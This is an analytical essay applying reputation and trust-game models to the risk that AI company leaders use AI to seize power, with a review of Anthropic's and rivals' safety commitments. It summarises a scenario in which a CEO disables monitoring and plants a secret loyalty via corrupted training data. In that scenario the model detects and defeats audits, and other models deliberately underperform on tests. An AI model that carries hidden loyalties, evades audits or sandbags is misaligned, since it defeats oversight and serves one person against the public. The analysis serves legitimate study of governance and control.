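| Betraying trust | Using the company's AI to gain personal power |
| A round | An occasion on which the leader could do this, and others would notice and respond |
| Round 1 | The last occasion on which others can still refuse |
| Committed type | A leader who would turn down such power at any price |

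### Why reputation might be enough

A leader who wants to rule first needs years and a great deal of help to get into a position to do so. Investors pay for the chips, researchers build the models, customers hand over their data and governments let the company operate. These people talk to one another, and all of them can withdraw their support. A leader caught using the company's AI for private ends could lose most of that support within days.

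The people dealing with the leader don't have to believe that the leader is principled. With a trust threshold of one half and a prior of one in a thousand that the player is principled, an opportunist in the trust game honours trust without fail until only ten rounds remain, and a leader who deals with staff and officials every week has hundreds of rounds. This can hold even if directors privately know that the leader is ambitious, as long as this isn't common knowledge. A leader who can't tell which month will be decisive also doesn't know when it is safe to stop pretending.

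The models support this argument for everyday temptations, such as overcharging a customer. Applying it to a seizure of power requires five premises: the leader will need other people's cooperation later, those people see what the leader does, they can withhold something the leader needs, enough occasions for cooperation remain, and those people think the leader may be principled.

### A leader who no longer needs anyone

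In every reputation model, an opportunist behaves well only to keep other people's cooperation in later rounds. An opportunist who will need nothing from them later betrays them, as in the final round.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could put a leader in this position. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. AI systems that obey one person could do these people's work and, after a coup, replace the allies who helped carry it out. All this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and armies and governments would have to adopt such AI before it could replace soldiers and officials.

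Reputation could then deter an attempt only because the attempt might fail. Let *V* be what an opportunist expects to get from the rest of an honest career, *G* what absolute power is worth to that person, and π the chance that an attempt succeeds. If failure costs the leader the career and nothing more, an attempt pays when

π*G* > *V*.

If *G* is 100 times *V*, a chance of success just above 1% is enough to make an attempt to seize power worthwhile for the leader. A leader who succeeds also loses the reputation, but no longer needs it.

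Punishment can deter far more. If failure also brings a penalty *P*, such as prison, an attempt pays only when

π > (*V* + *P*) / (*G* + *P*).

With *P* as large as *G*, and both 100 times *V*, the required chance of success rises from 1% to just over 50%.

These figures describe somebody who wants power very badly. People who are already rich and admired may value it only slightly more than what they have. If *G* is only a tenth larger than *V*, an attempt must be at least 91% likely to succeed to be worthwhile, even if failure isn't punished.

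A would-be ruler also has to rely on the AI, and so becomes the truster. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an October 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that a takeover by a chief executive with loyal AIs looks the same from outside as one by AIs that will later turn on the chief executive. The AIs' record of obedience would not show whether they were loyal, because AIs with plans of their own would also have obeyed until then.

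### Betrayal that leaves a clean record

Trusters can respond only to what they see. Fudenberg and Levine's payoff guarantee still holds when reports are noisy, as long as observers can tell good conduct from bad in the long run. If good and bad conduct produce identical reports, an opportunist can betray trust and keep a good reputation.

Secret loyalties would have this effect. An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while it works for one person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think leaders inside AI projects are the people most likely to create secret loyalties. A chief executive could order an AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors and eventually to military systems.

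The AI Futures Project's scenario follows this path. The chief executive of a fictional company has private use of an AI that refuses nothing and keeps no logs. The chief executive uses an investigation into spies as cover to persuade a few submissive employees to grant extra permissions, then disables some of the monitoring. Copies of the AI retrain the company's models on corrupted data, so that the next model seems to follow the published rules but serves the chief executive. A few months later the government sets up an oversight committee and removes the chief executive's special access. Rival companies demand an audit, which finds nothing because the model recognises the tests and defeats them.

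In trust-game terms, the betrayal takes place in a round that everyone records as honoured. Suppose the attempt fails if and only if it is discovered. If *G* is 100 times *V*, reputation alone prevents the attempt only when discovery is at least 99% likely. Adding a penalty as large as *G* lowers that threshold to about 50%.

Executives may be harder to catch than other insiders. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that they can often override security controls and justify unusual access, and that they may face "unprecedented temptation" when capabilities jump. A plausible excuse protects them just as it protects a borrower whose default might have been a mistake.

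A good reply is that the scenario rests on two assumptions that are in tension, as the AI Futures Project itself notes. It assumes that developers have learned to give AIs whatever goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has. Developers would find it hard to be sure they had instilled a goal they could not detect. The AI Futures Project also thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from creating secret loyalties, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AIs from developing unwanted goals on their own.

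Outside inspectors would help if they can watch training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They are to examine training pipelines as well as finished models, which matters because a secret loyalty would most likely enter through the pipeline. By November 2026 Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Their presence strengthens the reputation argument, but how much depends on whether the chief executive can hide anything from them.

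### Who can still say no

In the earlier example with unequal stakes, opportunists stopped revealing themselves once they had even a small chance of getting the final prize without the trusters' consent. So it matters who could refuse an AI leader late in the process, and what that refusal would prevent.

Staff have shown that they will object. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the company and its competitor OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning but stayed. But a resignation does a lab less harm if AI can do the work. By June, Anthropic's model was writing more than 80% of the company's code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

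Writing code is different from authorising access, however, and the chief executive in the scenario still needs those few submissive employees to authorise access. If people from separate teams had to approve every request, any of them could veto it. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company with more mature security would have had such a rule.

Directors can usually dismiss a chief executive, unless the chief executive controls their votes. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".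 A board that takes the accord seriously could be a real obstacle to a usurper, but the accord has no penalty for boards that don't.

Governments have more power than any board, but the scenario's government uses it too late, after the loyalties are in place. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that includes mandatory testing and embedded evaluators at every leading company. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block a model's training and internal use, as well as its sale. The government could then refuse early enough that it might still prevent a takeover. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the AI Futures Project supports the power to block despite "many huge problems" with it, because the alternative is to rely on companies to judge their own risks. But Congress has not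 enacted the plan, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Rival companies can resist a usurper even if nobody asks for their consent, so the scenario assumes that one company has a commanding lead. That lead is only three to six months over its American rivals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain that this could be enough because, once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of months may represent an enormous gap in capability. Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but such close competition protects everyone else only while research is slow enough to keep a few months' lead small.

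### How many occasions remain

Trust never begins if the game has fewer rounds than the final phase would take. With a prior of 0.1, that phase takes 22 rounds when the threshold is 0.9 and 230 when it is 0.99.

Interpreting these numbers requires a timeline. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an illustrative scenario in which companies racing at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this scenario, the second half of the progress takes only about three months.

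| Trusters can inspect and refuse | Occasions in 18 months | Occasions in the last 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 6 | 1 |
| Every month | 18 | 3 |
| Every week | 78 | 13 |
| Every day | About 550 | About 90 |

At a threshold of 0.9, monthly inspection offers too few rounds for trust to start. Weekly inspection is enough, but the final phase then covers the last 22 weeks, including the whole period of fastest progress. At a threshold of 0.99, only daily inspection provides enough rounds. These figures overstate the number of rounds because they assume equal stakes throughout, and an inspection does not count as a round if the leader has nothing to gain by cheating at that point.

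Slower development would add occasions. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. In the reputation models, though, delay helps if outsiders use the time to inspect the new AI model and can then say no, but it has no value in itself.

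There may also be no single decisive moment. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical that self-improving AI will suddenly take off. If capabilities grow steadily and several companies keep up, AI leaders gain power gradually, and trusters can respond to misuse before they grant more. An AI leader is then like a firm with a long future and no known last round. Reputation works much better under those conditions, although it may still leave room for a good deal of misconduct.

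People could also be unsure when the moment will come. This restrains an opportunist who shares the uncertainty, since acting too early means failure. But the leader will probably recognise the moment before others do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a small group could hide how capable its systems are, even by instructing a model to underperform on tests. A leader is best placed to betray trusters when he or she knows the moment has come and they think it is years away.

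### Which principles count

If everybody knew that no leader would turn down absolute power, then by backward induction, people who understood where their help was leading would refuse to help from the start, and no opportunist would reach a decisive moment. Real investors and employees might help anyway, perhaps because they have not thought about how it would end.

The committed type must also be committed to the right thing, which here is refusing to seize power. Many people would keep their word to an investor even when breaking it would benefit them, but fewer would refuse the chance to rule the world, so the relevant prior may be well below the probability that a leader is honest in the ordinary sense. A sincere leader may also take power because of deep principles. The fictional chief executive founded the company to cure diseases and fix the climate, and comes to fear that a panicking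 government will ruin this future. Good intentions and love of control are then both reasons to take power.

This is also a reason not to read the scenario as a claim about real people. The AI Futures Project assumes a power-hungry chief executive and lets readers decide how dubious that assumption is. The models also include a leader who would decline the power without any deterrent.

The project's members estimate a 2% to 20% probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AI systems do not take over themselves. The probability is higher if small groups are included. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely would halve the figures, to between 1% and 10%. The estimates are guesses, and they combine the chance that a chief executive gets the opportunity with the chance that this person takes it and succeeds. If the chance of getting the opportunity were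 25%, an overall estimate of 5% would imply a 20% chance that a chief executive who got it would become dictator.

At a trust threshold of 0.99, trusters accept at most a 1% risk of betrayal, so even the lowest of these guesses is too high. The comparison is rough, because the guesses cover all companies together and the risk from any one leader is smaller. But it shows how people can think well of a leader and still withhold trust. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but still wants the public to stop entrusting him with so much power. OpenAI's founders had a similar worry about themselves. In an email that later came out in court, Ilya Sutskever called it "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

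### Restraint between rival companies

Companies that might slow down together face a different problem, because each side is both truster and trustee. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They said competition prevents any company from slowing alone, and Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support.

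The reputation that helps here is one for reciprocity, which means slowing first and continuing only if the others slow too. With few rounds left, even this may not be enough. A company that considers only two plans, to slow down until its rival races or to race throughout, does better by slowing if the rival is likely enough to start by slowing too. The formula that Embrey and colleagues applied to laboratory games gives the required chance. With a temptation *a* of 2 and a victim's payoff *b* of −1, it is 6% over 18 rounds and 33% over four. If the loss from slowing alone is ten times as large, the required chances are 38% and 83%.

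Amodei relies on a further mechanism, the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company for that reason, and competitors then copy the practice to avoid losing staff. This doesn't require anyone to punish a rival or to believe that Anthropic would. It should work best for practices that recruits care about and that barely slow development. Amodei concedes that it works better for the leading company, and that leading accelerates the whole field.

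Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this delay very substantial when rivals are only months apart. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because other research continued during the delay. A company can thus give up a good part of its lead without delaying dangerous capabilities by much.

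Gan finds the same weakness on a larger scale. If one company adopts the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way. In Gan's scenario, which assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe, a common rule would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69 and reduce that probability to about 4%. Gan does not offer these figures as forecasts. The White House accord would not slow the race in this model, because it sets no limit on speed. About three quarters of the danger in the scenario falls in the last three months, when cooperation based on reputation would be most likely to fail.

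However, a shared risk of catastrophe may change the game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can each race or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI moves too far ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, they race. When it is high and each company responds only to the current state of the race, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. At intermediate risk, both are possible, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

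Both companies in this model hold back because they fear the disaster. Neither has a hidden type, so a reputation for fairness plays no part. If this description is right, leaders' beliefs about the danger matter more than their beliefs about one another's character. Root (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root finds that new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make rivalry worse, even when the game is repeated, but that cumulative risks to both countries could create conditions for cooperation.

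In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe choices, and the data did not support the researchers' planned comparison between levels of risk. If company leaders react the same way, a company that falls behind may race even when both sides know the danger is great.

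Secrecy weakens restraint in either kind of game. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag before a company's progress becomes visible lets it build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. This fits the companies' demand, as reported by Fortune (2026), for neutral rules with government backing and a way to verify that everyone is slowing down. Verification would have to cover other countries too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States cannot pause because China won't, and someone who is certain that China won't pause gains nothing from a reputation for reciprocating.

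### Predictions

If the mapping is right, several things follow.

- **Preparation comes before the visible takeover.** An opportunist acts while monitoring is weak, so the period to watch is the one in which AI first takes over a company's research and security work.
- **Advance notice of oversight can bring an attempt forward.** The scenario's chief executive acts in August because stricter supervision seems close. A law that announces strong controls for a fixed later date creates a last round just before that date, unless interim controls are already in force.
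- **Small abuses become rarer as the prize comes closer.** An opportunist who expects to gain power without anyone's consent will not risk the position for money or favours.
- **Agreements between companies break down from the end.** A company that expects a final sprint has reason to start slightly earlier, as laboratory players did, unless fear of a shared disaster outweighs the gain.

Some tempting conclusions do not follow.

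- **That a leader will seize power.** The models take the share of opportunists as given and cannot estimate it. They also assume that an opportunist would recognise the opportunity.
- **That a leader who loses people's trust has earned the loss.** In the final phase of the trust game, committed trustees can lose it as well.
- **That strict oversight is an accusation.** A truster with a threshold of 0.99 would insist on it for somebody who is 95% likely to be principled.
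- **That more competitors make everyone safer.** Close rivals make it harder for one leader to take over, but in Gan's model, adding companies makes each of them race harder.

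## Whether AI companies' conduct so far reveals their leaders' motives

The reputation models cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI leader is to be principled, so any estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as AI companies' record. The companies have made public promises about safety since 2023, keeping some and dropping others.

### How much an act can reveal

Conduct is evidence about motives only to the extent that principled and opportunistic leaders would act differently. Suppose observers start with a prior of 0.3 that a leader is principled. The leader then either does something easy, such as publishing a safety policy, or makes a sacrifice, such as giving up a large contract. The percentages below are illustrative, and Bayes' rule gives the last two columns.

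| Act | Principled leaders who would do it | Opportunistic leaders who would do it | Probability of being principled, if done | If not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 90% | 80% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Costly | 60% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.16 |

About fifteen acts that require little sacrifice change observers' beliefs as much as one that requires a large sacrifice, but only if each is separate evidence. In practice they aren't, because an opportunist who has decided to look responsible will do all fifteen. Failing to do even one of these easier acts counts heavily against a leader, because nearly every principled leader would have done it.

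A sacrifice is evidence of principle only if it deters opportunists, and opportunists will give up a lot to keep a clean record if the later prize is large enough. If half of them would give up the contract, rather than a tenth, giving it up would raise the probability that a leader is principled only from 0.3 to 0.34.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Anthropic got 80%, and Apple, which signed last, got 13%.

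This doesn't mean that the companies broke half their promises, because most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. A company could do the work, say nothing and score zero. Some companies also scored points without effort. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. All sixteen reported what their models can do, so that reporting is no evidence of any particular leader's motives. Wang and colleagues attribute it to market forces.

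The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats, the indicator most relevant to the risk that a leader might misuse the company's AI.

The scores measure a company's openness better than its honesty. They also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company may have planned the same work anyway.

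### Four companies weaken their pledges

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly grades AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven experts reviewed nine companies, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger levels. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

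Four companies under very different leaders dropped the pledge, and the pressure they share is a likelier explanation than any one leader's character. All four leaders could still be opportunists who never meant what they said, but because dropping the pledge was common, it is weak evidence about which leaders are principled. A leader who kept the pledge despite real losses would have given stronger evidence of principle.

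For the same reason, calls for a joint pause are weak evidence of leaders' motives. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each endorsed one, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time, under terms everyone can verify. Until those conditions are met, a company can endorse a pause without giving anything up.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's case is the best documented of the four. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and eleven others followed (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The policy matched levels of AI capability with safeguards. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

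Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. More demanding future ones, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. In return, the policy promises a public report on risks every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

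Some see a company using up a reputation that it built while its promise was easy to keep. A promise to pause requires nothing of the company until a model approaches the level that triggers it, and in the meantime it can attract staff and goodwill. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the critic Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had publicly rebuked somebody for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Mowshowitz adds that many people had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it then did.

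The timing fits this reading. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that less than nine months after the change, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Under the old policy, declaring that it had met a high threshold could have led to very costly safeguards or a pause. But people who honestly thought the promise was a mistake would also want to withdraw it before it took effect, so the timing is weak evidence about motives.

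Others think the commitment always depended on what rivals did. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press the US government to act. Anthropic could therefore stop keeping its promise if a rival raced ahead, much as a tit-for-tat player stops cooperating after the other player defects. Williams and Freund accept that the old promise was conditional in principle, but say that Anthropic let people think it was binding.

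The new policy is less like tit-for-tat than the old one. Under the old policy, Anthropic opened cooperatively, with strong safeguards, and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and promises to do more if all its serious rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If two companies both followed this rule and neither had a clear lead, they could wait for each other forever. Anthropic also acted on a forecast rather than on anything its rivals had already done. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen".

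Anthropic says it revised the policy openly in light of experience. It had always called the policy a living document, and it published the new version along with its reasons. Sam Bowman, who works there, said the company had misjudged how much policy and coordination there would be by now. Williams and Freund explain that the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would be so expensive. They were unhappy with the change at first but later accepted it, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow.

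Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, prefers an announcement in advance to a quiet breach later. But a leader who may revise any rule when circumstances change is not a committed type as reputation models define it. New information and new temptation tend to arrive together, because a company with a more capable AI model has learned something from it and also has more to lose by stopping.

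The three readings differ on one number, the share of principled leaders who would have dropped the promise under the same pressure. Suppose the prior probability that a leader is principled is 0.3, and 80% of opportunists would have dropped the promise. If half of principled leaders would have too, seeing it dropped lowers that probability to 0.21. If only a fifth would have, the probability falls to 0.10.

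### What would tell the readings apart

The readings make different predictions about what Anthropic will do next.

| What happens | If Anthropic is spending its reputation | If its restraint depends on rivals | If it revises on new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gains a clear lead | It finds reasons to carry on | It delays until it can show that the risk is contained | It delays if the evidence of danger is strong |
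| All serious rivals adopt strong safeguards | It matches only the cheap ones | It matches them all, and delays if necessary | It adopts those that the evidence supports |
| Evidence of danger grows, but rivals do nothing | It keeps its rules loose | It keeps its rules as they are | It tightens them, even at a cost |

The first two situations may never arise. Anthropic promises to delay if it leads, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also promises to match its rivals' safeguards, even if that means delaying, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained. When the leading companies are months apart, the third situation is the most likely to provide a test.

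In late 2026, Anthropic delayed training for six weeks, though according to Lotz no security incident forced it to. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026). No rival had agreed to do the same. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had told reporters that it began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

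This counts against the view that Anthropic is simply using up its reputation, but not by much. Pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from using its models internally to speed up research. The announcement also came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Shareholders could now punish the company for a delay, which made delaying more costly, but it had already sold them their shares.

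Before the six-week delay, Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Whether six weeks qualifies is debatable, given how little the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. On 2 December, Mowshowitz (2026) still called Anthropic's record mixed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wrote that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

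Outside checks give mixed evidence too. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's August report on risks and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that wanted to avoid restrictions would be slow to admit that. But Anthropic also showed METR extensive private data and let it publish its disagreement, which such a company would be reluctant to do.

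Other evidence is weaker. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met a goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. But Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself. Since version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic has also stressed that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but a company that will never pause has the same freedom.

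The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Whether the revisions tighten or loosen the rules matters more than how many there are. A company that learns from evidence should sometimes tighten a rule just when the rule has become burdensome.

### Refusing the Pentagon

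On the day version 3.0 took effect, Amodei met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, at the Pentagon during a dispute over a different set of promises (The Greek Courier, 2026). Anthropic's usage policy bars customers from using its model Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons that need no human oversight. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use, but Anthropic refused and lost the contract.

This is closer to the costly act in the first table. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for it, and is more hopeful about a stand a company takes now than one it promises to take later. That agrees with the theory, because a company that takes a stand now has already given something up, whereas it can still withdraw a promise.

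An opportunist might also have refused, to please staff and customers. Suppose 60% of principled leaders and 30% of opportunistic ones would have refused, and take the more lenient estimate for the withdrawn promise. Together, the two acts raise the probability that a leader is principled from 0.3 to 0.35, so someone who weighs both fairly could end up with almost the same estimate as before.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence work. An opportunist would do this for the money, but a leader who had come to believe that democracies need AI to defend themselves would do it too, so the reversals are no better evidence of motives than the weakened pledges. Anthropic made the same reversal but, unlike the others, set two narrower limits and gave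 up a contract to keep them.

A company's refusal to relax its usage limits is weaker evidence of its leaders' motives if the company can't tell whether anyone has violated them. When pressed about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei conceded he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

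In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record against criticism from Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies to promote AI safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides. Calvin listed nine things that seemed at odds with Anthropic's stated concern about AI, including the new scaling policy, $500 billion in deals for computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. Amodei pointed to actions that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and the clash with the Pentagon. He called some of Calvin's examples ordinary business and admitted that Anthropic could have handled others better.

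Comparing the lengths of such lists would be a mistake because each side chose what to include in its own. An item is evidence of motive only to the extent that principled and opportunistic leaders would act differently, and both are about equally likely to buy computing power. An act that the company could not avoid is also weak evidence. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release. The suspension kept a powerful model off the market, but either type of leader would have had to obey. Mowshowitz suspects that other constraints, some of which the public cannot see, led to several of the sacrifices on Amodei's list.

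### From a company's record to a leader's motives

In the trust game a single trustee decides, but many people make a company's decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, led the work on version 3.0 of the policy. Under the policy, the chief executive and another officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Version 3.0 therefore shows what an organisation did under competitive pressure, and is only indirect evidence of what Amodei wants.

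The dispute with the Pentagon may reveal more about Amodei personally. Some investors complained that he would not listen to experienced technology executives even about that conflict, according to a profile by The Information that 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). According to the same profile, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, his safety team's worries about GPT-3 helped delay a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. Behaviour that recurs in two different jobs is better evidence about the person, but it is less clear what this behaviour shows, because someone who ignores investors may be hard to overrule as well as hard to bribe.

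A leader's record on safety pledges also doesn't show whether they would seize power. A leader could drop a promise to pause and still turn down absolute power, or follow every safety rule in the hope of one day controlling a safe and obedient AI. Even when Anthropic refused the Pentagon certain uses of Claude, it put no limit on what its own leaders could do with it. Reputation deters leaders only while they need other people's cooperation, and good conduct now doesn't show that they will still need it later.

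Leaders who accepted controls on themselves would provide much better evidence of their motives. Anthropic recommends that AI companies restrict everyone's ability to get around internal rules, "up to and including the company's CEO", but it does not promise to do this alone. For its own part, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI's leadership to lose its power to override the company's safety advisory group. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

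A principled leader loses little by accepting binding controls on their power, but a would-be ruler loses the chance at absolute power. If 60% of leaders who would refuse absolute power accepted such controls, and only 2% of the others did, a leader's acceptance would raise the probability that they would refuse absolute power from 0.3 to 0.93. This inference depends on the controls working, because a leader who knows a way around them can accept them and lose nothing.
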